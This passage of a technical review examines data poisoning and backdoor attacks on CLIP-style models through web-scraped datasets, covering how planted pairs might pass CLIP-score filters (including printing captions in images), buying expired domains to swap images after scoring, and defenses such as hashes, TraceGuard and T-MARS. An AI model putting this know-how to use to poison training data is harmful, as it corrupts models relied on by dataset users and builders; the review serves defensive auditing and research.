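| Language and size | The caption's language and length, and the size of the image file | No |
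| Safety filter | Classifiers that look for unsafe captions and images | Unknown |
| Deduplication | Whether the pair or image repeats another | No |
| CLIP score | A threshold or a top percentage | Yes |
| Later curation | For example, an aesthetics score or a text detector | It can help or hurt |
| Sampling | Random choice | No |

It is uncertain whether an adversary's pairs would pass the safety filter, because some dataset makers build that filter on CLIP. For CommonPool, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, checked captions with a text classifier and images with a classifier that uses features from CLIP's ViT-L/14. Words printed in an image affect those features, so they might make the classifier more or less likely to flag it.

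Gadre and colleagues also published approximate counts for most of the steps, which show how many pairs were removed for reasons unrelated to the CLIP score.

| Step in building CommonPool | Pairs left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct links with alt text, 2014–2022 | 88 billion | |
| Download attempted | 40 billion | 45% |
| Download succeeded | 16.8 billion | 42% |
| Passed the safety filter | 13.6 billion | 81% |
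| Not a near-duplicate of a test image | 13.1 billion | 96% |
| Random sample for the largest pool | 12.8 billion | 98% |

An adversary could avoid some of these losses by keeping the server online and using a harmless, original image, but would still face the two random steps. Gadre and colleagues shuffled the 88 billion links before downloading, so each link had a 45 percent chance of being tried, and the final sampling reduced the chance of inclusion to about 44 percent. The smaller pools are random subsets of the largest one, so the chance falls to 4.4 percent for the large pool of 1.28 billion pairs and 0.04 percent for the small pool of 12.8 million. These figures assume that Common Crawl captured the page.

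### How often would printed words pass the threshold?

The synthetic-word test, which scores an image of a word against that word as its caption, gives a rough estimate for the CLIP gate. With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the scores have a mean μ of 0.317 and a standard deviation σ of 0.030. If they follow a normal distribution, the share above LAION-2B's threshold *t* of 0.28 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-t}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{0.317-0.28}{0.030}\right)=\Phi(1.23)\approx 0.89$$

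where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. About 89 percent of the one-word images would pass, compared with the roughly 10 percent of all pairs that passed LAION's thresholds. At LAION-400M's threshold of 0.30, the estimate is 71 percent.

The conclusion depends only partly on the assumption of a normal distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of any distribution can lie *k* or more standard deviations below its mean. Here *k* is 1.23, so at least 60 percent of the images would pass.

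A bigger problem is that the test images differ from what an adversary would plant. They show one word on a blank background, while a poisoned pair usually needs a particular picture. A picture unrelated to the caption may lower the score, and nobody has published the average score for such combinations. Captions are also usually longer than a word. Lin and colleagues found that scores fell gradually for very long pairs of words, so the estimate may be too high for whole phrases.

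LAION-2B contains real images that passed mainly because of their text, such as the 3 million pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 when Lin and colleagues painted over the words. These pairs don't show how often printed words raise a poorly matching image's score above the threshold, because LAION-2B excludes pairs that scored below it.

The other filters can also remove the images behind the 89 percent figure. The caption "dog" is shorter than LAION's 5-character minimum, and an image of a word on a plain background can compress to less than its 5 KB minimum. Many other short captions ended up in the group with no detectable language, which the estimate for the English threshold doesn't cover.

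The 89 percent is a rate across a collection of words, not the chance that a given pair will pass, because ViT-B/32 gives the same image and caption the same score every time. The model and threshold for LAION-2B are public, so anyone can check in advance whether a pair will pass. If an adversary uses only pairs that pass this check, their pass rate at this filter could be close to 100 percent, though resizing or compressing an image may change its score slightly.

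Even a pair that is certain to pass the CLIP filter could be excluded at another stage. A pair with a 44 percent chance of reaching CommonPool's largest pool and an 89 percent chance of passing the CLIP filter has a 39 percent chance of doing both. For the small pool, the combined chance is 0.04 percent.

A claim about inclusion should specify how many pairs the adversary plants and how many have to get in. If each of ten pairs has an independent 39 percent chance, the chance that at least one gets in is over 99 percent, but the chance that all ten do is less than 1 in 10,000. Assuming independence is reasonable for the random steps in building CommonPool but less so for the crawl, since a crawler that never visits a site misses every pair on it.

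### Percentage cutoffs, unknown models and text detectors

A filter that keeps a top percentage has no fixed threshold, so the adversary has to guess the cutoff. This may not be difficult. The top 30 percent of CommonPool by ViT-B/32 score starts at 0.281, and about 88 percent of the one-word images would score above that. If a filter kept only the top 10 percent, the cutoff would be higher and fewer of the one-word images would pass.

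The scoring model matters more, because DataComp's CLIP-score filter uses ViT-L/14 and Lin and colleagues published no synthetic-word scores for that model. Their mean for ViT-B/32 can't be used instead, since the two models' scores are on different scales. Westerhoff and colleagues found that misleading words cause errors more often in ViT-L/14 than in ViT-B/32, so printed captions may well work on it too, but their test does not measure what share of such images would pass the filter.

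The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the model. It applies the same normal approximation to the synthetic-word scores that Lin and colleagues measured for five models.

| Scoring model | Mean and standard deviation | Share above 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.317 ± 0.030 | 89% |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 0.368 ± 0.042 | 98% |
| DataComp large pool, unfiltered | 0.338 ± 0.034 | 96% |
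| DataComp medium pool, unfiltered | 0.268 ± 0.024 | 31% |
| Text-free LAION subset | 0.163 ± 0.065 | 4% |

The last column shows that a pass rate calculated for one model is a poor guide to the pass rate of a filter that uses another. It doesn't predict what five real filters would keep, because nobody would use 0.28 for all five models. If the model is kept secret, the adversary can't check a pair in advance, but printed text still has an advantage because CLIP models trained on web data generally learn to read.

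A filter that looks for text can turn the advantage of a printed caption into a disadvantage. If the filter discards every image with detected text, as Lin and colleagues did for their text-free subset, a printed caption can help only if the detector misses it. If the filter masks the text before scoring, as in *T-MARS*, an image that shows only a word has nothing left to match its caption.

Other curation steps may have a similar effect without detecting text. DataComp-1B, which Gadre and colleagues built by combining their two best filters, contains 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs in the largest pool. The CLIP-score filter alone keeps about 3.8 billion. If DataComp-1B uses the same CLIP cutoff, about 36 percent of the pairs that pass it also pass the second filter. An adversary who plans only for the CLIP score would lose many pairs to the second filter.

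### Starting from a picture that already matches

Some poisoned pairs don't need caption text printed in the image. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended small logos into images and left the captions unchanged. Image generators trained on these images added the logos even when prompts didn't mention them.

The logos changed the CLIP score between image and caption by only 0.008 on average. Jang and colleagues say that an adversary could easily get past a CLIP filter by choosing images that already score high. The small change supports this, since an image that scores 0.32 would typically still score at least 0.31 afterward, well above LAION-2B's threshold. But they inferred this from the change in score and did not run the images through a web dataset's filter.

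The attack also depends on many poisoned images. After a model was fine-tuned on images made with the generator Midjourney, a logo appeared in 10.5 percent of its pictures when a quarter of the training images had the logo, and in 45 percent when all of them did. A quarter of LAION-2B would be 580 million pairs. Jang and colleagues instead envisioned an adversary uploading a complete dataset to a sharing site and a user downloading it for fine-tuning, which requires neither a crawler nor a CLIP threshold.

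Their results also point to a weakness of any filter that judges pairs one at a time. Each image looks normal on its own, and the logo becomes suspicious only when it recurs across images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could spot the repeated logo when shown several images together, but Jang and colleagues considered this too expensive for routine use.

### Changing an image after the filter has scored it

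Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an adversary can bypass the CLIP filter. LAION scored each image once, but users download whatever its link leads to later. Someone who gains control of the address can replace the image, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get the replacement.

An adversary can sometimes gain control of an image's address cheaply, because domain names expire and anyone can then buy them. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that expired ones hosted 0.71 percent of LAION-400M's images and 0.29 percent of LAION-2B's. They estimated that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M, another dataset of image links, was vulnerable on the day of its release because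 some of its domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect.

To test whether so few images could matter, the researchers trained a ViT-B/32 model on LAION-400M after replacing some of the images in their own copy. They put each target picture in place of 1,000 images whose captions suited the adversary's goal. They replaced only images hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total.

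| Goal | Images replaced per target | Successful targets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP assigns the picture to a chosen wrong category | 1,000 | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter flags a harmless picture | 1,000 | 90% |

A thousand images are only 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M. (The appendix gives a figure ten times smaller, which must be an error.) But Carlini and colleagues tested just ten targets for each goal, in one training run. The attack succeeded on 6 of 10 targets for one goal and 9 of 10 for the other, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, about 31 to 83 percent and 60 to 98 percent. The experiment shows that the attack can work even if the attacker doesn't control the captions, but it doesn't give a precise success rate.

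This route and the one through printed captions have different weaknesses.

| | Pair planted before the crawl | Image changed after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | The adversary writes it | Already fixed in the dataset |
| CLIP filter | Scores the poisoned pair | Scored only the original image |
| Printed caption text | Can raise the score | Not needed |
| People affected | Everyone who uses the dataset | Those who download after the change |
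| Main uncertainty | Whether the pair passes every gate | Whether users download again and check the image |

People keep downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month and at least seven of LAION-2B.

They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. By April 2022, about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release the year before, but no domain they examined appeared malicious. Websites resize, compress and replace images all the time, so a changed image alone is weak evidence of an attack.

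If users applied a second CLIP filter after downloading the images, captions printed in the images could again help them pass. Many users select subsets of LAION by the CLIP score in its metadata, but that score was computed from the image LAION originally downloaded. To check whether today's images would pass, an auditor would have to score them again. If the auditor used the same ViT-B/32 model, a large difference between the old and new scores would identify pairs worth inspecting.

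### What content hashes protect

Carlini and colleagues recommend defending the dataset with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the exact contents of a file. The dataset's makers publish a hash for each image, and the download program discards any image whose hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues suggest the SHA-256 standard, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

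| Dataset | Hash of the image's contents |
|---|---|
| CommonPool | SHA-256 |
| LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after Carlini and colleagues contacted LAION |
| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M | SHA-256, added after Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only |
| MMC4-FF and OBELISC | None as of 2023 |

The LAION row needs caution because Carlini and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the datasets include image hashes. In their overview of the datasets, they mark LAION-400M and LAION-5B as lacking them, and note that LAION-5B's hashes cover only the text of the link and caption. Later they write that both datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images. The overview probably describes the situation before they contacted LAION. Their account also predates Re-LAION-5B, the 2024 replacement, so an auditor of that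 dataset should check its files for image hashes.

Hashes added after CLIP filtering can't prove that an image is the one the filter scored. LAION did not save its original images, so the hashes for its datasets presumably come from later downloads and protect against changes made after those downloads.

Hashes also protect only people who check them. Carlini and colleagues added the check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they logged, but only as an option. Users who turn it on lose many images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A perceptual hash, which stays similar when a website resizes or compresses an image, would keep more of them, but an adversary could alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matched the original's.

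A hash doesn't protect against a pair that was already poisoned when the crawler found it, and instead guarantees that every user gets the poisoned image. For this case, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. That would make an attack more expensive but also discard ordinary pairs that appear on only one site.

### The missing test

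A limited search of arXiv found no published experiment that printed captions in images, put the resulting pairs through a complete dataset pipeline and counted how many got in. The evidence for this route comes from separate results, mainly the synthetic-word scores and the drop in score when researchers remove text from real images. These results support the claim that printed text can help a pair pass a CLIP filter, but not that it secures inclusion.

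An auditor can run most of the missing test without putting anything on the web. The auditor copies a random sample of CommonPool to a private disk and adds marked test pairs, which are harmless pictures with harmless captions that don't match them. Each picture appears in three versions: unaltered, with its caption printed on it, and with unrelated words of the same length and size printed instead. The third version shows whether a higher score comes from the matching words or just from the presence of text. The auditor then applies the language, size, safety, duplicate and CLIP filters, along with any later curation, and records which step, if any, removes each pair.

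With 1,000 pictures, a pass rate near 89 percent would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Repeating the CLIP step with several models would show how much an adversary loses by not knowing which model the filter uses. The test requires no training, and the auditor should delete the test pairs afterward so they can't end up in a shared dataset.

The auditor can estimate how likely a crawler is to find a page, which a private pool can't show, by checking how many of a random sample of existing web pages appear in Common Crawl's past snapshots. New pages on an unknown site would probably appear less often, so the result is best treated as an upper estimate.

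## Judging what a planted pair would teach the model

A planted pair can enter a dataset and still fail to teach the model what the adversary wanted. The adversary's chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{included}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{included})$$

An attack with planted pairs works only if enough of them reach the training set and the model then learns what the attacker intended. Where a CLIP filter decides which pairs to keep, printing each pair's caption in its image makes the pairs more likely to get through. But it may also make the attack less likely to work once they do, because a model that can match an image to its caption by reading has less to learn from the rest of the picture. Published success rates come from attacks that used pairs without printed captions, so multiplying them by the pass rates of images with printed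 captions could overstate the risk.

### How few pairs are enough

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to study such attacks on models like CLIP. They tested targeted poisoning, which makes the model assign one chosen image to a wrong category, and backdoor attacks, which do the same for any image that carries a trigger. Their trigger was a small checkerboard patch.

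The targeted poisoning attack paired the chosen image with several captions that mentioned the wrong category. The backdoor attack put the patch on many different images and paired them with captions from the target category. CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder were then trained on the altered datasets.

| Goal | Training pairs | Planted pairs | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
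| Targeted poisoning | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Backdoor | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

The model chose among 1,000 categories, so chance can't explain these rates. They are still imprecise, with a margin of error of 14 to 17 percentage points if each rate comes from 32 trained models.

The number of planted pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 patched images worked about as well among 3 million pairs as among 50,000, but 75 patched images became less effective once the dataset had more than a million pairs. Consistent with this, Carlini and colleagues later succeeded with only 1,000 replaced images per target in LAION-400M.

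None of the planted pairs in the table had to pass a CLIP threshold, because the researchers added them directly to the datasets. The 3 million pairs came from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) and the 15 million from YFCC100M. A photograph captioned as something else entirely would probably have failed LAION's filter.

### Better captions and newer defenses

Later attacks succeed more often. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao and colleagues observed that a caption taken from the wrong category usually also describes a background, and that an unsuitable background weakens the false association. Their method selects captions whose background suits the category and generates more when there are too few.

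One experiment used one million training pairs from CC3M, with 24 target images and 35 planted captions for each. Success rose from 15 of the 24 images (62.5 percent) with an earlier method to 23 (95.83 percent). With so few targets, the 95 percent confidence interval for the higher rate runs from about 79 to nearly 100 percent. On a million YFCC pairs, success rose from 16 to 22 images.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 40 percent that Carlini and Terzis achieved, because 35 captions in a million pairs is 35 times the share of three in 3 million.

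Yao and colleagues tested their attack against three defenses. During training, RoCLIP re-pairs each image with the most similar caption from a random pool. SafeCLIP applies the usual image-caption loss only to pairs it classifies as safe, and CleanCLIP fine-tunes the finished model on clean data. The table compares their results with those in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the attack with 100,000 pairs from CC3M.

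| Defense | Success that remained, Yao and colleagues | Fall in success, Li and colleagues | Change in ordinary accuracy, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 70.8% | 92.9 points | −17.8 points |
| CleanCLIP | 75.0% | 0.2 points | +11.4 points |
| SafeCLIP | 64.2% | 4.6 points | −55.4 points |

The two groups disagree sharply about RoCLIP. The size of the dataset and the training settings could both explain this, so neither result settles how RoCLIP would perform on billions of pairs. (The 64.2 percent for SafeCLIP can't be a share of 24 images, since 15 would be 62.5 percent and 16 would be 66.7. It may be a misprint or an average.)

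A 2025 defense, OTCCLIP, also gives images new captions, but it compares parts of each image with individual words instead of using one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* reports that OTCCLIP lowers attack success to 0 percent in most cases. The paper also helps explain why SafeCLIP reduces accuracy. When poisoned pairs make up 0.5 percent of the data, SafeCLIP classes more than 70 percent of the clean pairs as risky.

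Captions printed in images could weaken defenses that choose new captions for those images. If the planted words are visible in the image, a model that can read them may choose another caption with the same words, leaving part of the planted association in place. This is an inference from how the defenses work, not a measured result.

### What CLIP-score filtering removes

The comparison in *TraceGuard* covers 19 attacks and includes a filter that uses only the CLIP score. For each attack, the main table gives recall, the share of planted pairs that the filter removed, and the false positive rate, the share of clean pairs that it removed. Neither rate measures whether the attack still worked, which Li and colleagues tested separately by training models on the remaining data.

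The table shows the eight attacks on image-text training and retrieval.

| Attack | Method | Planted pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | One image with captions from a wrong category | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| MM-Poison | Images of one category with captions from another | 99.7% | 4.7% |
| BadCLIP | Optimized visual trigger | 97.7% | 3.6% |
| Patch Backdoor | Patched images with captions from the target category | 97.4% | 4.6% |
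| ToxicTextCLIP | Wrong captions with suitable backgrounds | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | Visual trigger designed to be harder to detect | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Common trigger word and slight changes to the image | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| C² Attack | Manipulated concepts | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Another nine attacks target models that generate text about images. The filter removed 96.6 percent of the planted pairs in one of them, VL-Trojan, but no more than 13.2 percent in any other, and none in two. The last two attacks come from image-only training, and the filter removed 6.5 and 18.2 percent of their planted pairs. Across all 19 attacks, it removed an average of 36.5 percent of the planted pairs and 4.6 percent of the clean ones.

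Discarding 5 percent of the pairs at random would catch about 5 percent of the planted ones. For several attacks, filtering by CLIP score catches little more than that, or even less. It works very well when the caption has nothing to do with the picture, because such pairs fall to the bottom of the ranking. An adversary who relies on mismatched pairs therefore has a strong reason to raise their scores, either by starting from a better match or by printing the caption on the image.

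The rates don't predict what LAION's filter would catch. The filter in *TraceGuard* had a false positive rate near 5 percent, which suggests that it discarded only about the lowest-scoring 5 percent of each dataset. LAION discarded about 90 percent of its pool, so its threshold should catch more. But many of the test datasets already contained well-matched pairs. The average pair in the related CC12M scores above LAION-2B's threshold, so a planted pair with a typical CC12M score would probably pass.

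The BadCLIP row is also doubtful. In Li and colleagues' main table, the CLIP score detected 97.7 percent of BadCLIP's planted pairs. In a separate experiment with a similar cutoff, set to wrongly flag 5 percent of clean pairs, it detected only 2 percent. They may have used different versions of the attack in the two experiments, but they do not explain the difference.

### Removing most of the pairs may not stop the attack

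The CLIP-score filter removed 93.7 percent of ToxicTextCLIP's planted pairs, but the attack's success rate fell by only 46 points. The undefended attack succeeded 93 percent of the time in the main comparison, so about half of its success remained. Even a few missed pairs can matter. In another test of the same attack, Li and colleagues removed only the 91 percent of planted pairs that their own method had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they removed every planted pair, the rate fell to 1.6 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap is very large.

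Their method, also called TraceGuard, looks for relationships among pairs. For example, it checks whether images similar to a given image also have similar captions, and whether an unusual phrase recurs across suspicious pairs. It removed an average of 98.4 percent of planted pairs and 5.4 percent of clean ones. After this filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1 percent of the time in 13 of the 19 tests. But the method removed 5 to 10 percent of the pairs in datasets that contained no planted pairs, and 20 percent of those in a mixture of several clean sources. An auditor therefore can't treat a flagged pair as evidence of an attack.

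Li and colleagues also tested adversaries who knew about TraceGuard and tried to evade it, but not the CLIP-score filter. Evasion sometimes weakened the attack itself. Changing both the images and the wording in BadCLIP++ lowered TraceGuard's detection rate from 100 to 1 percent, but also lowered the attack's success rate without any defense from 87 to 8 percent. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative wordings lowered detection to 13 percent without clearly weakening the attack.

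None of the 19 attacks, as Li and colleagues describe them, prints its caption in the image, so the comparison can't show how well a CLIP-score filter would work against an attack that does. It does show that a planted pair can avoid the lowest scores and still affect the model. CLIP-score filtering removed only a quarter of BadCLIP++'s planted pairs, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 5 percentage points from around 90 percent. Any conflict between passing the filter and affecting the model would therefore come from printing the caption rather than from the high score itself.

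### Why a printed caption may teach less

Even without printed text, a model can fit a planted pair in a way that doesn't help the adversary. Training raises the similarity between the image's vector and the caption's. Carlini and Terzis point out that it can do this by moving the image's vector, as the adversary wants, or by moving only the caption's. They therefore used many different captions, because moving one image's vector is easier than moving the vectors of all its captions.

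If a caption is printed in the image, the model can also fit the pair by reading it. Varying the captions would not prevent this if each image showed its own caption, because reading would work for every pair.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a batch holds 32,768 pairs, the temperature is 0.01, and a planted photograph scores 0.15 with every caption, including its own. The probability *p* of its own caption is then about 0.00003. Since the push to raise this caption's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, training pushes almost as hard as it can to connect the photograph with the false caption. Now suppose the caption is printed in the photograph and a model that reads gives the pair a score of 0.30. Then

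$$p = \frac{e^{0.30/0.01}}{e^{0.30/0.01} + 32{,}767\,e^{0.15/0.01}} \approx 0.99$$

and 1 − *p* is about 0.01. The push is roughly 100 times weaker, and some of what remains may improve the model's reading instead of connecting the picture with the caption.

Experiments on ordinary training data only partly support this reasoning. Lin and colleagues' models classified objects poorly after training on images full of caption text, but the kinds of pictures in the training sets may have caused this.

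*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) finds that a backdoor in image-only contrastive learning works only if the model learns both the trigger and the ordinary content of the planted images. If the trigger dominates, the planted images have a weaker connection to the target category. Printed words could dominate in a similar way, but the study concerns training without captions, so it can't show that they do.

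However, blurring the text in Cao and colleagues' training images did not improve ordinary accuracy, which suggests, though not conclusively, that reading had not greatly interfered with learning about objects. The experiments in *T-MARS* also suggest that images remain useful for training when both the picture and the printed text match the caption.

This evidence is weaker for a planted pair than for an accurately captioned one. If a photograph of a dog has "dog" printed on it, the model can still learn what dogs look like from the many other dog photographs in the dataset. Only the planted pairs support a false association, so if the model fits them by reading the printed text, it won't learn the association from anything else in the dataset.

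The order in which a model learns could also help the adversary. Yao and colleagues found that their attack succeeded 50 percent of the time by the second of ten passes through the data. A model that learns the false association before it can read well might keep some of it. It is unknown how much would remain after long training on billions of pairs.

### Which goals fit the shortcut

Getting a model to respond to printed words is a different problem from getting it to misjudge a photograph that contains no text. The table separates three adversary goals.

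| Goal | Is the printed text there at test time? | Fit with printed captions | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a printed name or logo with a description | Yes | Plausible | Logos in the training data of image generators |
| Misclassify any image with a small patch | No, only the patch | Doubtful | Patches without printed captions |
| Misclassify one photograph without text | No | Poor | False captions without printed text |

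The fit is an inference in all three rows. For the first goal, the adversary wants to later use what the model learns by reading, but the effect could still be narrower than intended. If an image shows a brand name and its caption gives the name followed by praise, the model can match the two by the name alone, so training may do little to connect the name with the praise.

Jang and colleagues' success with logos in image generators doesn't necessarily carry over to CLIP. An image generator learns to produce pictures, so it can't ignore the rest of an image in the way CLIP can when it matches a caption by reading the text in the image.

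A test of the first goal needs a baseline model trained without the planted pairs. CLIP models already tend to classify an object by a word written on it, so a printed name could change the result even if the pairs had taught the model nothing.

Carlini and Terzis found that a trigger patch covering less than 1 percent of an image was enough for a backdoor, which shows that models readily learn from small marks. But if the planted image also contains the words of its caption, the model may learn from those words and ignore the patch.

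The third goal conflicts most directly with printing the caption. The adversary needs the model to connect the picture itself with a false description, but the model can fit the pair by matching the printed words to the caption instead. An auditor therefore can't assume that a high pass rate for printed captions and ToxicTextCLIP's 95.83 percent success would apply to the same pairs.

Researchers could measure the conflict by training two models on private copies of a dataset. Both copies would contain the same harmless planted pairs, but only one would have the captions printed in the images. The researchers would then test both models on images without text. The models would have to be large and well trained enough to read text in images. Misleading words barely affected even the models trained on DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs, so a comparison with one million pairs could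 easily find no conflict just because the models had not yet learned to read.

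## Choosing a filter with caption text in mind

Caption text in images affects a trained model even if nobody planted it. Which of these images a filter should keep depends on what the model is for. Images that match their captions only through printed words make a model worse at recognizing objects, but they also teach it to read, which some uses require.

### What each kind of image is worth

In a controlled experiment for *T-MARS*, Maini and colleagues measured how much different kinds of image-caption pairs contribute to training. They altered images from ImageNet-Captions, a set of photographs captioned with their titles and other metadata, to make five kinds of pairs.

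| What matches the caption | How the pair was made | Change in accuracy per million added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text | Title printed on its own photograph | +0.27 |
| Picture, with unrelated text | Words from a random LAION caption printed on the photograph | +0.24 |
| Picture, without text | Photograph left unaltered | +0.23 |
| Nothing | Photograph replaced by an unrelated picture | −0.80 |
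| Only the text | Title printed on an unrelated picture | −0.89 |

Accuracy here is almost certainly measured from 0 to 1, so adding 10,000 text-only pairs would lower it by about 0.9 percentage points. Maini and colleagues added at most about 90,000 such pairs. If the values were percentage points, even that many would have changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, too little to measure. The values apply only to additions of roughly this size, not to a full million.

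All the models trained for 600 steps with batches of 1,024 pairs, regardless of training set size, so each bad pair took the place of a good one. This probably explains much of the harm. It would also explain why text-only pairs did about as much damage as mismatched ones, since neither kind shows the model what the object in the caption looks like. The experiment doesn't show that learning to read does additional damage.

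The three positive values are too close to rank because each comes from only three training runs per setting, but they suggest that a matching picture is equally useful with or without text on it. To make this a fair test, Maini and colleagues included 90,000 text-only pairs in the starting set. Without them, the models gained little from reading text and treated the printed titles as noise.

The test used only ten ImageNet categories, so the values apply to object recognition and say nothing about reading.

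### When the model has to read

Lin and colleagues tested reading with BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images and caption them. They trained BLIP models on different sets of 3 million LAION-2B pairs, then fine-tuned each one for several tasks. TextVQA and TextCaps require the model to read text in the image, while VQAv2 and COCO mostly require it to recognize what the image shows.

| Training set | TextVQA | TextCaps captions | VQAv2 | COCO captions |
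|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.4 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 115.6 |
| Only images with text | 19.1 | 92.1 | 68.9 | 108.9 |
| Only images without text | 13.7 | 41.5 | 71.2 | 116.2 |
| Images with text that shares no word with the caption | 14.0 | 44.6 | 71.1 | 116.3 |
| CLIP score falls by 0.3 or more without the text | 18.4 | 91.1 | 64.2 | 95.3 |

The question-answering columns give accuracy in percent. The caption columns give CIDEr scores, which measure similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100.

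Compared with random data, training only on images with text raised TextVQA accuracy from 15.4 to 19.1 percent and lowered the COCO caption score from 115.6 to 108.9. Removing all images with text raised the COCO score by only 0.6 and lowered the TextCaps score by 12. Accuracy at finding the right TextCaps image for a caption also fell, from 56.3 to 31.8 percent.

All the images in the fourth row contain text, but the model trained on them reads hardly any better than one trained on images without text. BLIP therefore seems to learn to read from pairs in which the image's text repeats the caption, and a filter that removes caption text removes exactly those pairs.

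Choosing pairs whose scores depend more on the text doesn't always help, even on reading tasks. TextVQA accuracy was highest, at 21.1 percent, after training on pairs whose score fell by at least 0.2 without the text. Raising that minimum to 0.3 lowered accuracy to 18.4 percent. Each row appears to be a single training run, so small differences in TextVQA mean little, but the gaps in TextCaps are large.

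Cao and colleagues argue that CLIP doesn't need to recognize text because a small, separate network can do it. This makes sense for a system that sorts photographs by subject, but less so if CLIP's image encoder will be part of a model that answers questions about menus or receipts, unless the builder also adds a text reader. Yu and colleagues also caution against simply removing images with text, since they can help with tasks that require reading.

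### How the filters work

A plain CLIP-score filter keeps pairs that score well for any reason. Several alternatives try to discount or remove caption text.

Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023) introduced a text-matching filter in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*. It reads the text in each image and discards the image-caption pair if at least five characters match the caption and the text-recognition confidence is at least 0.8. The rule misses shorter matches, such as a printed "dog". Most of the failures the researchers saw involved text in languages other than English.

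The T-MARS filter masks all detected text in each image, scores the masked image against the original caption and discards the pairs with low scores. The model then trains on the original images. For example, if a photo of a wine bottle still matches its caption with the label masked, the photo goes into the training set with the label intact. A model could therefore still learn to read from the kept pairs, but Maini and colleagues focused on classification and retrieval and did not measure how well it reads words.

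| Filter | Pairs it discards | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Low-scoring pairs | One CLIP pass |
| Text match | Pairs whose image text matches the caption | Detecting and reading text |
| T-MARS | Pairs that score low with the text masked | Detecting text, then one CLIP pass |
| No text allowed | All images with detected text | Detecting text |
| Flipped CLIP score | Pairs that score low in mirror image | One CLIP pass |

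Maini and colleagues estimate that reading the text takes about ten times as much compute as masking it. The flipped score takes even less because it needs no text detector, but flipping also reverses objects whose orientation matters, such as digits.

They also tested two filters that ignore text. C-SSFT fine-tunes a pretrained OpenCLIP model on Conceptual Captions and discards the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest average scores during fine-tuning. C-RHO scores each pair with a model trained on Conceptual Captions and subtracts the score given by a model trained briefly on the pool. It keeps the half of the pairs with the largest differences.

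The next table combines two results from *T-MARS*. The middle columns, calculated from the published rates, show what each filter would keep of the 500 LAION pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted by hand. A pair is "harmful" if nothing in the image matches the caption or only the text in the image does. The last column gives the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 models trained on filtered versions of a pool of 64 million LAION pairs.

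| Filter | Pairs kept of 500 | Harmful share of kept pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 24% | 26.3% |
| C-SSFT | 441 | 24% | 28.2% |
| C-RHO | 288 | 19% | 28.7% |
| Text match | 323 | 8% | 29.1% |
| T-MARS | 250 | 5% | 32.5% |

Accuracy rises as the harmful share falls, which fits the values from the controlled experiment. Something else also affects accuracy, since C-SSFT raises it by almost 2 points while barely changing the harmful share. The figure for text matching may be too favorable, because the filter removed a much larger share of the hand-sorted pairs than of the training pool.

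T-MARS and text matching both discard more than 90 percent of the text-only pairs. They differ most on pairs in which both the picture and the text match the caption. T-MARS keeps 48 percent of these, and text matching keeps 22 percent. However, T-MARS also discards about a third of the pairs that have a matching picture and no text, because they score in the lower half even though a person would say the picture matches.

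A filter that discarded every image with text would, with a perfect detector, keep 252 of the 500 pairs, 7 percent of them harmful. These figures are so close to those for T-MARS that I would expect similar object recognition from the two, though the comparison doesn't include such a filter. Maini and colleagues argue that it would waste useful images. They attribute this approach to Radenovic and colleagues, whose filter actually discards only images whose text matches the caption.

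### Results on the same pool

DataComp allows filters to be compared on a raw pool. The table shows results from *T-MARS* for the medium pool of 128 million pairs, with a ViT-B/32 model trained on each selection. VTAB is a collection of varied image tasks.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
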